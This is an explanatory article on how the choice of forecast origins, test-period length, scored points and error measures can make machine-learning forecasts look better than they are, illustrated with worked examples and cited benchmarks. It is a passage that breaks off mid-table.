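# How the choice of test points, test period and error measure can flatter machine-learning forecasts

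## What a forecast test measures and how a score can mislead

A forecasting model uses past values of a quantity, such as a share price, the demand for electricity or the rainfall at a weather station, to estimate future values. To test the model, researchers hold back part of the data, usually the most recent part, and have the model forecast it. They then summarise how far off the forecasts were in a single number, the error, where lower is better.

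A forecast's error score depends on the model, but also on which data the tester held back, which points in that data the tester scored, and which formula combined the individual errors into one number. The tester, who often also built the model, makes all of these choices. A low error can therefore come from a good model or an easy test, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

### Origins, horizons and test windows

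Every test forecast starts from a *forecast origin*, the last moment whose data the model may use. The *horizon* is the number of steps the forecast extends past the origin. A *test window* is one origin and the steps forecast from it. A *test point* is one forecast value paired with the value that occurred. The *test period* is the full span of time from which the scored forecasts come.

The simplest design, called a fixed-origin evaluation, uses one origin. The tester fits the model to all the data before that point, forecasts what follows and computes the error once. This is quick, but the result is easily distorted. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, a guide to forecasting software, warns that an outlier or a sudden shift in level just after the origin can put a poor model ahead of a better one.

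*Rolling-origin evaluation* repeats the test from many successive origins and averages the errors. Svetunkov gives an example with 25 observations and a horizon of three steps. The first origin is observation 15, so the model forecasts observations 16, 17 and 18. The origin then moves forward one observation at a time until it reaches 22, which gives eight windows and 24 errors. Only ten different observations serve as targets, and most of them are forecast three times, so the 24 errors provide less independent evidence than errors on 24 different observations would.

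Forecast origins can be spaced so far apart that part of the test period is never scored. *CastFSR* (2026) tests a forecasting method on five electricity markets, among other data. Each market has 60 origins spaced 48 hours apart, and each window covers 24 hours, so the test scores 60 days and omits the 59 days between them, about half of the test period. *CastFSR* states this and limits its comparisons to the sampled days. A reader who knew only the start and end dates would assume about twice as many test points.

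Tashman observed in 2000 that researchers had paid attention to the choice of series and error measure but had not formally analysed how to run the test itself, which made accuracy studies hard to replicate or compare.

### Why the data must stay in time order

In much of machine learning, testers set aside a random fifth of the examples for testing and train the model on the rest. This is harmless for unrelated photographs, but with dated records the training data then include days before and after each test day. The model is therefore filling gaps in a known history, which is easier than forecasting.

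*RainCheck* (Alve, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) measured how shuffling the data affects a model's score, using daily rainfall from 35 stations in Bangladesh. A random forest (an average over many decision trees) predicted whether the next day would be wet from only the station and the date. The score was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly drawn wet day above a randomly drawn dry one; guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.889 when the data were shuffled before being split into training and test sets. When it was trained on years through 1999 and tested from 2005 on, it scored 0.835, below the 0.859 of a simple table of how often it rains at each station at that time of year. Rain tends to fall on many stations at once, and the shuffled training data included neighbouring stations' rainfall on the days being predicted.

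This kind of leak can occur even when the split looks careful. Many neural networks train on short, overlapping sequences cut from a longer series. If the tester cuts the sequences before dividing them into training and test sets, values from the test period end up in the training sequences. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compared this order with dividing the series first and found that ten-fold cross-validation, which uses each tenth of the data once as the test set, was especially prone to the problem.

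Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) allow an exception to this rule in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, a tutorial on common errors in such tests. They accept shuffled cross-validation for models that use only a fixed number of recent values, provided that the series' statistical properties stay constant over time and the model's errors are not correlated with one another. The exception does not cover a wandering price level, because its statistical properties change over time.

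### From many errors to one number

The forecast error at time t is the value that occurred minus the forecast, eₜ = yₜ − ŷₜ. Hyndman, in *Forecasting in R*, gives the usual ways to average it. Over n test points:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |eₜ|

MSE = (1/n) Σ eₜ²

RMSE = √MSE

The mean absolute error (MAE) weights each miss in proportion to its size. The mean squared error (MSE) squares the misses before averaging them, which gives large ones more weight. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE, so it is in the same units as the data. Four errors of 2 give an MAE of 2 and an RMSE of 2. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 also give an MAE of 2, but their RMSE is about 2.65.

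All of these measures are *scale-dependent*, meaning that their size depends on the units and on how much the data vary. The RMSE of a price forecast is a hundred times larger in cents than in dollars. The same model also usually has a smaller RMSE when it is tested in a month when prices vary less.

### The naive forecast and the random walk

A forecast's error is hard to judge without a baseline. The simplest baseline is the *naive forecast*, which repeats the last observed value. For data with a strong cycle, the *seasonal naive forecast* repeats the value from one cycle earlier, so last January's sales become the forecast for next January. On *IND-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial data, the plain naive forecast had an aggregate scaled error (an error divided by that of a naive method) of 1.217, against 1.000 for the seasonal one. The plain version is therefore easier to beat on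 seasonal data.

Neither benchmark is easy to beat. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple forecasts, cites a study across several businesses in which half of the forecasts did not improve on the naive forecast. For one kind of series, no method can be expected to improve on it.

That series is the *random walk*, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step: yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + ε. The step averages zero and does not depend on anything that came before. Now write any rival forecast as today's value plus an adjustment d, which the rival computes from data up to today. Its error is ε − d, and its expected squared error is

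E[(ε − d)²] = σ² + E[d²]

where σ² is the variance of the step. The cross term, −2E[εd], vanishes because the step is independent of everything that d could depend on. The sum is smallest when d is zero, which is the naive forecast. Any other adjustment, however sophisticated the model behind it, adds its own average square to the error. (The naive forecast also has the lowest expected absolute error if steps up and down are equally likely.)

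By the same reasoning, error grows with the horizon. The variances add up over k steps, so the naive forecast's RMSE is √k times its one-step value. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, finds that the dollar–euro rate from 1999 to 2009 behaved almost exactly like a random walk, with a standard error of 0.00775 one day ahead and 0.035 twenty days ahead. Anyone who overlooked the horizons would think these figures came from two methods, one more than four times as accurate as the other, but both come from the same method on the same series.

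"Best" here means best on average, so another method can still win a particular test by luck. Hewamalage and colleagues tested forecasts on a simulated random walk with rolling origins. The naive forecast had an RMSE of 0.96, and three machine-learning models scored between 0.98 and 1.01. They also used a random walk to show how future data can leak into a forecast. A method that first splits the series into fast and slow components had an RMSE of 5.65 when it split only past data, compared with 3.46 for the naive forecast. When it split the whole series in advance, including future values, its RMSE fell to 3.12. A clear win over the naive forecast on data like these is therefore a reason to check for a leak.

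Real prices are only approximately random walks, so a model might find some structure in them. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, looked for it in the S&P 500 share index, forecasting each day's close from the day before over 966 test days. The naive forecast's RMSE was 53.16 index points. Their best model, a three-layer neural network, averaged 53.97 over 30 training runs. That error looks small on an index that rose from roughly 4,500 to over 6,000 in that time, but it is slightly larger than the naive forecast's.

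### A worked example: 250 test days

Suppose the test period for a price series has 250 trading days, 200 calm and 50 turbulent. The naive forecast misses by 0.5 on each calm day and by 2.0 on each turbulent day. Its mean squared error is (200 × 0.25 + 50 × 4) / 250 = 1.0, so its RMSE is also 1.0. The turbulent days account for four fifths of the squared error, although they are only a fifth of the test period.

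Now take a model whose errors are always 10% larger than the naive forecast's.

| Days scored | Naive RMSE | Model RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 200 calm days | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 50 turbulent days | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| All 250 days | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 20 of the calm days | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The new model has a reported RMSE of 0.55 on 20 calm days. An earlier publication gives an RMSE of 1.0 for the naive forecast over the full year. Comparing the two figures makes the new model look 45% better, but it is less accurate than the naive forecast on every day.

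Both figures are correct and reproducible, but comparing them is a mistake because the 1.0 includes 50 turbulent days and the 0.55 includes none. The author tested the model on 8% of the available points. If the paper had reported the naive forecast's error on those same 20 days, it would have shown a 10% deficit for the model instead of an advantage.

### Why plots of lagging forecasts look so good

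Hewamalage and colleagues complain that many papers test their methods on "a handful of somewhat randomly picked time series" and present plots of forecasts against actual values as proof, without a simple benchmark or a meaningful error measure.

In a one-step test with rolling origins, the naive forecast is the actual series moved one step to the right. On a chart 20 centimetres wide that covers 250 days, one step is 0.8 millimetres, so the two lines nearly coincide. The error on a given day is the vertical gap between them, but a reader notices the distance to the nearest part of the other line, which is to the side when the series rises or falls steeply. At this scale, a forecast that missed a crash entirely and caught up the next day will look as if it had followed the crash down.

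Trained networks can produce the same picture. *Asset Price Forecasting using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes a stock-price forecast that seemed "almost impeccable" until a plot of fewer days showed it trailing the price. *Time Series Forecasting Models Copy the Past* (2022) studies this copying in three widely used types of network.

Correlation between forecast and actual price has the same weakness, because it mostly reflects the slow drift in price, which yesterday's price already captures. Every S&P 500 model in Sitaula and Opitz's test had a correlation of about 0.997, and so did the naive forecast. Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, tested five current foundation models, which are trained on large collections of series and applied to new ones without further training. The models' forecasts of index-futures prices had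 correlations above 0.9996 with the actual prices. The no-change forecast had an even higher correlation, and no model beat it on error in any of 160 combinations of model, input, horizon and market.

A plot can also make a good forecast look bad. The naive forecast from a single fixed origin is a flat line, which no real price would follow. Hewamalage and colleagues measured an RMSE of 3.04 for that flat line and 35.22 for a neural network when forecasting a simulated random walk 60 steps ahead.

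### Chance, selection and the missing reference

The 0.55 in the worked example could have come about in more than one way. One is chance. The author may have finished the model and then waited for 20 days of fresh data, during which the market happened to be quiet. Chance can also favour a particular training run. The luckiest of 180 runs of Sitaula and Opitz's single-layer recurrent networks scored 52.99, just below the naive forecast's score, although no configuration's average came close to beating the naive forecast.

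Removing turbulent days from a full year of data as outliers is a form of selection, and so is reporting only the best of several results. Even an entirely reasonable choice can decide the outcome. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, scored 19 methods on the same customer data from a marketplace. Their firm's own method ranked second when they scored forecasts of total sales and seventeenth when they scored each customer separately.

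In either case the 0.55 misleads because it has no proper reference. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of Autoformer, a neural network for long-range forecasting, which had a reported MSE of 1.447 on exchange rates 720 days ahead. The original paper compared it with other elaborate models and left out the naive forecast, which has an MSE of 0.817 on the same test. Later papers reused the test and made the same omission. A reference computed on the same points would reveal a calm test period, because the naive error would be small too. It gives less protection against an author who keeps only the days on which the model happened to win.

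Researchers can produce misleading scores without intending to. Hewamalage and colleagues attribute the flawed tests to a gap in training, because forecasting developed among statisticians and econometricians and its testing methods are not widely known in machine learning. Researchers who know the methods can still make mistakes. In a paper about evaluation choices, Islam and Mohammed disclose an error of their own that had reversed one of their results before they caught it.

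## Choosing the length and timing of the test period

Researchers have published tests on even fewer days than the 20 calm ones in the worked example. In *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2020) reviewed methods for predicting the next day's electricity prices, which an auction sets for all 24 hours at once. They found papers that tested a new method on a few weeks of data, one week or, in one case, a single day.

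The usual design took four weeks, one from each season, and the review cites 20 papers that used it. With 13 weeks in each season, there are 28,561 possible sets of four, so someone whose method handles price spikes badly could pick weeks with few spikes. Picking the weeks at random would remove that bias, but four weeks would still represent the year poorly. Some winter weeks are sunny and windy and others are neither, and prices behave differently in each. The test would also miss most rare situations. For example, prices can jump when several power plants are down for maintenance at once, but if that happens in only one week of the year, a random set of four weeks has a 1 in 13 chance of including it.

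Lago and colleagues recommend testing on at least one year of data. Their own benchmark covers five markets and tests on the last 104 weeks, about two years, of each. They use whole weeks because prices follow a weekly cycle. If Mondays are harder to forecast than other days, a test period with an extra Monday has a higher average error. In retail forecasting, *The cost of ensembling* (2025) tests on one complete year so that fluctuations within the year do not affect the results.

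A minimum length of one year ensures that the test period covers every season, but a single year can't show how much winters differ from one another. It may also contain no *regime change*, meaning a lasting shift in how the series behaves. The test periods in the electricity benchmark end between December 2016 and December 2018, so a good score on them is little evidence of how a method would have performed during the European energy crisis of 2021 and 2022.

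### How many independent errors a period contains

A short test period also leaves few independent errors, and a large number of windows can hide this. Errors close together in time tend to be similar. A model that underestimates electricity demand at noon during a heatwave will probably underestimate it at one o'clock too, so the second error adds little information.

The size of this effect can be worked out. Suppose a test produces n losses (absolute or squared errors, for example), each with variance σ². Neighbouring losses have correlation r, and losses k steps apart have correlation rᵏ, a pattern called *first-order autocorrelation*. The variance of the average loss L̄ is then

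Var(L̄) = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) rᵏ], summed over k from 1 to n − 1

The 1 in the brackets comes from the variance of each loss on its own. The sum comes from pairs of losses, since there are n − k pairs that lie k steps apart. When n is large, k/n is negligible wherever rᵏ still matters, and the sum of rᵏ approaches r/(1 − r). The bracket becomes 1 + 2r/(1 − r), which simplifies to

Var(L̄) ≈ (σ²/n) × (1 + r)/(1 − r)

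An average of m independent losses would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the *effective sample size*:

n_eff = n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

With 1,000 windows and r = 0.9, the average carries roughly as much information as an average over 1,000 × 0.1/1.9, or about 53, independent windows. Its standard error (the typical distance between the measured average and the long-run one) is 4.4 times what 1,000 independent windows would give.

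Packing more windows into the same period therefore barely increases the effective sample size. If the tester deletes every second window, 500 remain and the correlation between neighbours falls to 0.9², or 0.81, but the effective sample size is still about 52. Doubling the length of the period at the original spacing would raise it to about 105.

The r in the formula is the correlation between losses, which can differ from the correlation between the raw errors. Errors in a share-price forecast may be uncorrelated in direction but still cluster by size, with calm spells of small errors and turbulent spells of large ones. The RMSE then depends on how many spells the test period contains. The formula also requires the series to behave the same way throughout, so it can't correct for a season or regime missing from the test period.

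### Overlapping and disjoint windows

Current benchmarks place their test windows differently. *GIFT-Eval* (2024), a widely used benchmark for general-purpose forecasting models, reserves the final tenth of each dataset for testing and divides it into *disjoint* windows. Each window starts where the previous one ended, so no value is a target more than once. The number of windows is capped at 20 per series. The TIME benchmark, by Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), also uses disjoint windows, but sets the length of each test period to cover complete seasonal cycles.

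*QuitoBench* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead moves its test window one step at a time, so a test period of T steps contains T − H + 1 windows at horizon H. Its data are records of traffic to the software services of Alipay, a Chinese payment platform. For the hourly data, T is about 1,536, which gives about 1,489 windows at a horizon of 48. Xue, Zhu and colleagues argue that this makes the error estimates far more stable than GIFT-Eval's sparse windows do.

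Those 1,489 windows overlap heavily. Neighbouring windows share 47 of their 48 targets, and only 32 disjoint windows fit in the 1,536 steps. A simple model of the effect of this overlap assumes that the error on a given hour is the same whichever window forecasts it, and that errors on different hours are independent. Two windows k steps apart then share 48 − k targets, so their average errors have correlation 1 − k/48. Putting these correlations into the variance formula in place of rᵏ makes the bracket roughly 48. The effective sample size is therefore about 1,489/48, or 31, almost the same as the number of disjoint windows.

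Neither assumption is exactly right. Forecasts of the same hour from different origins differ, so the overlapping windows contain somewhat more information than assumed. But errors on neighbouring hours are usually correlated, which reduces the information in both designs.

GIFT-Eval's rule would give 20 windows covering 960 hours if applied to the same hourly series. QuitoBench has 74 times as many windows but covers only 1.6 times as many hours. If all of QuitoBench's windows were independent, its standard error would be 88% smaller than GIFT-Eval's. Under the simple model it is about 20% smaller, and GIFT-Eval could get the same reduction by dropping its cap of 20 windows.

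Dense windows have the advantage of testing a model from every starting hour, because they move forward one step at a time. Disjoint 48-hour windows all start at the same hour of the day, so a model that happens to do well from that hour gets credit for it in every window. Xue and colleagues are also right that at long horizons GIFT-Eval may test a series on only one or two windows, so the score depends on exactly where they fall. But at a horizon of 512, their own 1,025 windows, each starting an hour after the last, span the same time as three disjoint ones.

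QuitoBench describes two different splits, so the length of its test period is also unclear. In the main text, the test set runs from 28 July to 19 August 2023. These 23 days match the 552 hourly steps and 3,312 ten-minute steps in the paper's table of statistics. In the appendix, the test set is the last 10% of each series, or about 1,536 hourly steps and 590 ten-minute steps. The published window counts follow from the appendix's split.

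| Data and split | Test steps | Time covered | Windows at horizon 48 | Disjoint windows at 48 | Disjoint windows at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, appendix | 1,536 | 64 days | 1,489 | 32 | 3 |
| Hourly, main text | 552 | 23 days | 505 | 11 | 1 |
| Ten-minute, appendix | 590 | 4 days | 543 | 12 | 1 |
| Ten-minute, main text | 3,312 | 23 days | 3,265 | 69 | 6 |

Under either split, the whole test falls within one summer, so it excludes Lunar New Year, even though Xue and colleagues describe holiday-driven spikes in some of the services. The order of the models may still be sound, but the evidence for that is its rank correlation of 0.865 with their order on an older collection of public datasets, not the number of windows.

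Overlapping windows do no harm if the tester doesn't count them as separate evidence. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) repeats its analysis on 400-day windows, each starting one day after the last, so neighbouring windows share 399 days. It reports the percentage of windows with a positive result to describe how persistent the effect was, and states explicitly that this is not a count of independent replications.

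The same problem arises across datasets. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, note that GIFT-Eval's 97 test configurations come from only 28 datasets, and that results on configurations from the same dataset rise and fall together. They calculate that the benchmark can reliably detect only differences of at least 6.8 places in average rank, while neighbouring models in its top ten are typically 0.91 places apart. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 48 times as many datasets.

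### How much rankings change with the dates

If test periods contain this little information, moving the dates should often change which model wins. Monahan and da Silva (2026) measured this in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, using daily levels of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) from 425 monitoring stations in Europe and 365 in the United States. Each test covered two years, with one origin at the start of each month and forecasts one to seven days ahead.

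In one comparison of nine models, shifting the calendar changed the winning model in 85.9% of cases, where a change means that the two runs had different winners on at least four of the seven horizons. Only 0.5% of the scored forecasts had the same date and horizon in both runs. When only the refitting dates were shifted and the scored days stayed the same, the winner changed in 22.8% of cases. Most of the instability therefore came from scoring different days.

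For comparison, if the winner of each run were chosen at random from nine models, two runs would have different winners 89% of the time. The test covered every season twice, but it had only 24 forecast origins, and the models were often close in accuracy. Rankings were steadier at stations where the models clearly differed. A two-year test period can therefore still give an unstable result if it includes few forecast origins.

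The *LiveHouse-TS* benchmark (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects forecasts from pretrained models before the outcomes exist and scores them as the data arrive. Over four consecutive weeks, the lead on CRPS passed between Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS. CRPS rates a forecast of the whole range of possible values, and lower scores are better.

The paper's main results come from a single month, June 2026. Moirai-2.0 had the best average rank on CRPS, while TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, three of the four weekly leaders, had the worst among the eight pretrained models. Because older benchmarks with fixed test data rank Chronos-2 first, Wen and colleagues conclude from the June results that those benchmarks fail to capture how models perform in live use. But rankings that can change this quickly are weak evidence about either kind of benchmark.

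Both studies changed the dates of the test as well as its length, so they don't show how long a test period would have to be before the rankings stopped changing.

### The case for short test periods

The most important reason to keep a test period short is that recent data resemble the conditions in which the model will be used. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) ranked 19 language models on WildTime-arXiv, a dataset with results for separate years, by their average score over all past years. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct ranked first for all 11 target years because the older results kept outweighing the newer ones, although Qwen3-32B-thinking was the better choice in 10 of those years.

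Averaging errors over a long test period can hide the fact that one model has overtaken another. Reporting each year separately shows the change without discarding the earlier data. Testers need that data because they can't tell from the latest few weeks alone whether a new lead will last. They can reasonably give the latest year more weight when choosing a model, provided the data cover all its seasons.

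Another objection is that a long test period leaves less data for training. This is a real drawback in a fixed-origin test. In a rolling-origin test with retraining, each observation is added to the training data once the origin has passed it, so only the earliest forecasts rely on the shorter history. The electricity benchmark has six years of data per market, which leaves four years for training before the first test day. After the test, the tester can train the final model on all the data. The conflict remains for short series. For example, 18 months of history isn't enough for both a year of testing and training a model that needs to learn a yearly season. The tester should then state that the test covers only part of a year.

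Pretrained models don't need training data from the test series, but their training data may include other series from the test period. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model trained on one country's share index through 2020 has learned the shape of the COVID-19 crash and can reproduce it when forecasting another country's index over the same months. A safe test period starts after the model's training data end. For a new model, that may be only a few weeks ago, which leaves only a short test period. The remedy is to treat the result as provisional and keep scoring the model as new data arrive.

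The last objection to a rolling test is that retraining a large model at each of 365 origins takes a lot of computation. Meyer and colleagues note that the tester can instead train the model once and move only the origin, so each additional window takes no more computation than producing one forecast.

However, training models only once can change which one scores best. Monahan and da Silva also compared models trained once with models refitted every month, scoring both on the same days. The two methods picked a different winner from the three models at 35.3% of the European stations and 31.5% of the American ones. Training for the trained-once models ended almost two years before the test began, but closing that gap had little effect on how often the winners differed. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), which prompted their study, had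 reported a reversal at a single station in Elche, Spain. Monahan and da Silva found no change of winner there, so the general pattern is better supported than the original Elche result.

Training once is therefore a fair test of a model that its users will also train once. For other models, the tester can retrain less often while keeping the same number of origins. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) does this with retail data, using test periods of 364 days or 52 weeks. It moves the origin forward one step at a time but retrains the model only after a set number of new observations. Retraining monthly instead of daily would cut the training runs in a one-year test from 365 to 12.

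### Setting the length, spacing and number of origins

The following procedure puts these points in the order in which a tester has to decide them.

1. Write down how far ahead the model will forecast in use, how often it will issue a forecast and how often its users will retrain it. The test should match all three as closely as the budget allows.

2. Make the test period a whole number of the longest cycle in the data. For data with both weekly and yearly patterns, that means at least 52 whole weeks, and preferably 104. List the known shocks and regime changes that fall inside the period and any important ones that fall outside it. If less than a full cycle is available, say which seasons are missing.

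3. Estimate the correlation between successive losses from data before the test period, and work out how many losses the test needs. Suppose the daily loss has a standard deviation of half its mean, and the tester wants a standard error of 5% of the mean. That takes (0.5/0.05)², or 100, independent losses. With r = 0.5 the test needs 300 days, so one year is enough. With r = 0.9 it needs 1,900 days, more than five years. If only one year is available in that case, the standard error will be about 11%, and the tester should report it. (If the correlation does not fade steadily, for example because of a weekly cycle, average the losses over blocks of several weeks and use the spread of the block averages instead.)

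4. Start with disjoint windows, which show roughly how much separate evidence the period can hold. Move the origins closer together if the model will issue forecasts more often than that, or if the disjoint windows would all start at the same hour or on the same weekday when real forecasts won't. Report the number of disjoint windows next to the total. If computing costs limit the number of origins, spread them over the whole period instead of shortening it.

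5. Choose the retraining interval separately from the spacing of the origins. If the test has to retrain less often than users will, run both schedules on a small sample of series and check whether they favour the same model.

6. Fix the start date, end date and spacing before looking at any test results, because a search over possible split dates can produce a winner by itself.

7. Once the main result is in, report the error for each quarter as well as for the full period, and repeat the test with all the origins shifted by half their spacing. The shifted run is a check and shouldn't replace the main result if it happens to look better. If the leading model changes between the two runs, the test has not identified a best model, and the choice can rest on cost or simplicity until more data arrive.

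## Choosing which test points to score

A tester doesn't have to score every point in the test period. Some models are too slow or expensive to run from every origin, some values are missing, and some hours may be of no practical interest. The share of points scored is the number of scored test points divided by the number that could have been scored. Whether leaving points out makes the result misleading also depends on how the tester chose the points and how unevenly the errors are spread, so a result based on most of the points can be more misleading than one based on a few.

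### Random subsets and rare large errors

Suppose a test has 1,000 points, and the model misses by 1 on 990 of them and by 20 on the other ten. The MSE is (990 × 1 + 10 × 400) / 1,000 = 4.99, so the RMSE is 2.23. The ten points with large errors make up 1% of the test but 80% of the total squared error. Without them, the RMSE falls by more than half, to 1.0, while the MAE falls only from 1.19 to 1.0.

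If the tester scores 50 points drawn at random, the probability that the sample leaves out the first large error is 950/1,000. If it does, the probability that it also leaves out the second is 949/999, and so on. The product of the ten factors is 0.597, so the sample misses all ten large errors about 60% of the time.

| Large errors in the sample | Probability | MSE | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
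| 0 | 59.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 31.7% | 8.98 | 3.00 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 16.96 | 4.12 | 1.76 |
| 3 or more | 1.1% | at least 24.94 | at least 4.99 | at least 2.14 |

Averaged over all possible draws, the MSE is 4.99, the same as for the full test, so a random subset is unbiased in that sense. But no single draw gives a value near 4.99. Most draws give a fifth of it, and the rest give far more than 4.99. A tester who draws one sample in good faith will therefore publish a flattering score more often than not.

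The RMSE is too low even on average. Take two samples with MSEs of 1 and 9. Their average is 5, whose square root is 2.24, but the two RMSEs are 1 and 3, which average 2. The square root compresses large values more than small ones, so the average of the roots is always below the root of the average unless all the samples agree. This is a case of *Jensen's inequality*. The size of the gap follows from the definition of variance. If R is the RMSE of a random sample, then

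E[R]² = E[R²] − Var(R)

E[R²] is the MSE of the full test, so the more the RMSE varies from sample to sample, the further its average falls below the full test's RMSE. In the 1,000-point example, the sample RMSE averages 1.91 instead of 2.23. A tester with several samples can avoid this by averaging their MSEs before taking the square root, but that doesn't help a tester with only one sample.

Separate random samples are even more misleading in a comparison. If two testers score the same model on independent samples of 50 points each, there is a 48% chance that one sample contains a large error and the other contains none. One tester then reports an RMSE of 1.0 and the other at least 3.0. If both testers used the same 50 points, their scores would match, but both could still be far too low. A tester would need 258 points, about a quarter of the test, to bring the chance of missing all ten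 large errors below 5%.

Real errors can be this uneven. Clark, Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *The Abuse of Popular Performance Metrics in Hydrologic Modeling*, examined models of river flow across a large sample of catchments. They found that two of the most widely used scores in hydrology have substantial sampling uncertainty, because a few data points can control the sum of squared errors. A river model's score may therefore depend mostly on whether the test includes a few particular days.

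### Subsets that depend on what happened

Drawing test points at random at least gives each one the same chance of being scored, whereas choosing them by their outcomes can change which forecast looks best.

Suppose demand for a spare part is 10 units on one day in ten and zero otherwise, and nothing known beforehand shows which days will be which. The constant forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, 1 unit. Compare it with a forecaster who never expects demand and one who expects it every day:

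| Forecast for every day | MSE, all days | MSE, only days with demand | MSE, only days without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 81 | 1 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 100 |

The forecast of 1 is the best of the three over all days, but not on either subset. The forecaster who raises the alarm every day gets a perfect score on the days with demand, even though that forecast is the worst overall by a factor of ten.

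Public discussion of forecasts concentrates on extreme events, such as a recession that economists failed to predict. A forecaster judged only on those events does best by exaggerating. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) names this problem and shows that restricting an ordinary evaluation to extreme outcomes is bound to discredit skilful forecasts when little of the variation is predictable.

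Removing outliers creates the same problem in the other direction. The last column of the table covers only the days left after a tester deletes the unusual ones, and on those days the forecast that ignores demand is perfect. Deleting the points where the tested model made its largest errors is worse, because it improves any model's score.

Some test values need to be removed. A thermometer that reads 900 degrees is broken, and no forecast should be penalized for failing to predict that value. The tester can identify such values from maintenance logs or physical limits, without looking at any model's errors, and can report the score with and without them.

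Replacing faulty values instead of removing them leaves artificial points in the test. *Fidel-TS* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of energy, weather, traffic and building data, fills short gaps with a straight line and sets longer gaps to zero. The longer gaps make up at most 0.155% of any dataset, and Xu and colleagues conclude that they bias the evaluation negligibly. That may be right, but their small share of the data doesn't prove it, since 1% of the points produced 80% of the squared error in the 1,000-point example. Scoring the models with and without the filled points would show whether the bias is negligible.

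A tester who has good reason to focus on extremes can choose test points using only what was known when the forecast was made. Suppose that on some days a maintenance notice raises the chance of demand for the spare part to one half. The best forecast on those days is 5 units, with an expected squared error of 25, compared with 50 for a forecast of 10. Scoring only the days with a notice still rewards the best forecast, because the tester picked them without using their outcomes. For forecasts that give probabilities, Lerch and colleagues discuss weighted scoring rules, which emphasise extreme values but still score every day.

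### Easy points that dilute the error

Adding easy test points improves a score much as leaving out hard ones does. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and any reasonable model forecasts this correctly. If half the points in a test have zero error for this reason, the MAE and MSE are half their daylight-only values. The RMSE is multiplied by √½, which makes it about 29% lower.

Including night hours lowers the RMSE more in winter than in summer. Calgary has about eight hours of daylight in late December, so two thirds of the points fall at night and the RMSE over all hours is 42% lower than over daylight hours alone. In late June the nights last less than eight hours and the reduction is about 18%.

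Fidel-TS includes solar output from nine sites in Calgary, and its error formulas average over every hour of each window, including the night. For forecasts one day ahead, PatchTST, a widely used neural network, has an MSE of 0.159, and iTransformer has 0.147. If night hours were exactly half of the test and free of error, both errors would double when scored on daylight alone, to 0.318 and 0.294, and the ranking would not change. But comparing iTransformer's 0.147 with a result from a study that scored only daylight hours would unfairly favour iTransformer.

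Measures of explained variation are affected more strongly. R² is one minus the MSE divided by the variance of the data. Suppose daytime output has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and the model's daytime MSE is 0.6, so its daytime R² is 0.4. Adding an equal number of night hours, when output is zero and the model correctly predicts zero, halves the MSE to 0.3. It also raises the variance to 1.5, because the data now include the difference between day and night. R² rises to 0.8, although the daytime forecasts are no more accurate.

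Whether to include night hours in the test depends on how the forecast will be used. A grid operator who needs a full day's profile can reasonably include them, as long as they are included throughout the comparison. A tester who leaves them out should define night by the position of the sun, which is known in advance. Removing every hour with zero output would also remove the hours when snow covered the panels, and those hours are among the hardest to forecast.

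### How test code discards the last windows

Testers also leave out points by accident. Neural networks process test windows in batches because graphics processors handle many windows at once faster. The number of windows rarely divides evenly by the batch size, so the last batch is usually incomplete. PyTorch, a popular neural network library, has a setting called drop_last that discards this incomplete batch. If the setting is on during testing, the latest windows are not scored.

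ETTh1, a popular dataset of hourly readings from an electricity transformer, has a test period of 2,880 hours. At a horizon of 720 hours, this gives 2,880 − 720 + 1 = 2,161 windows. Dropping the incomplete final batch removes 17 windows when the batch size is 32 and 113 when it is 512. With batches of 512, the final 113 hours of the test period appear in no scored window, and many earlier hours appear in fewer windows than they should.

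The setting began as a fix for another error. *XCTFormer* (2026) explains that averaging the batch errors without regard to batch size gives a small last batch too much weight. With four batches of 512 windows and one of 113, each batch would count for a fifth of the score, so a window in the last batch would count 4.5 times as much as any other. Older code solved this by discarding the last batch, which gives its windows no weight. *XCTFormer* keeps every batch and weights each batch's error by the batch's size, which is now the more common solution.

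In *TFB*, a broad benchmark of forecasting methods, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how much the setting matters. They tested three networks on ETTh2, a second electricity-transformer dataset, at a horizon of 336 hours. That gives 2,545 windows, and the batch size determines how many of them are discarded.

| Batch size | Windows discarded | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
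| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | 0.4120 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | 0.4084 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.3999 | 0.4726 | 0.4022 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.3750 | 0.4539 | 0.3921 |
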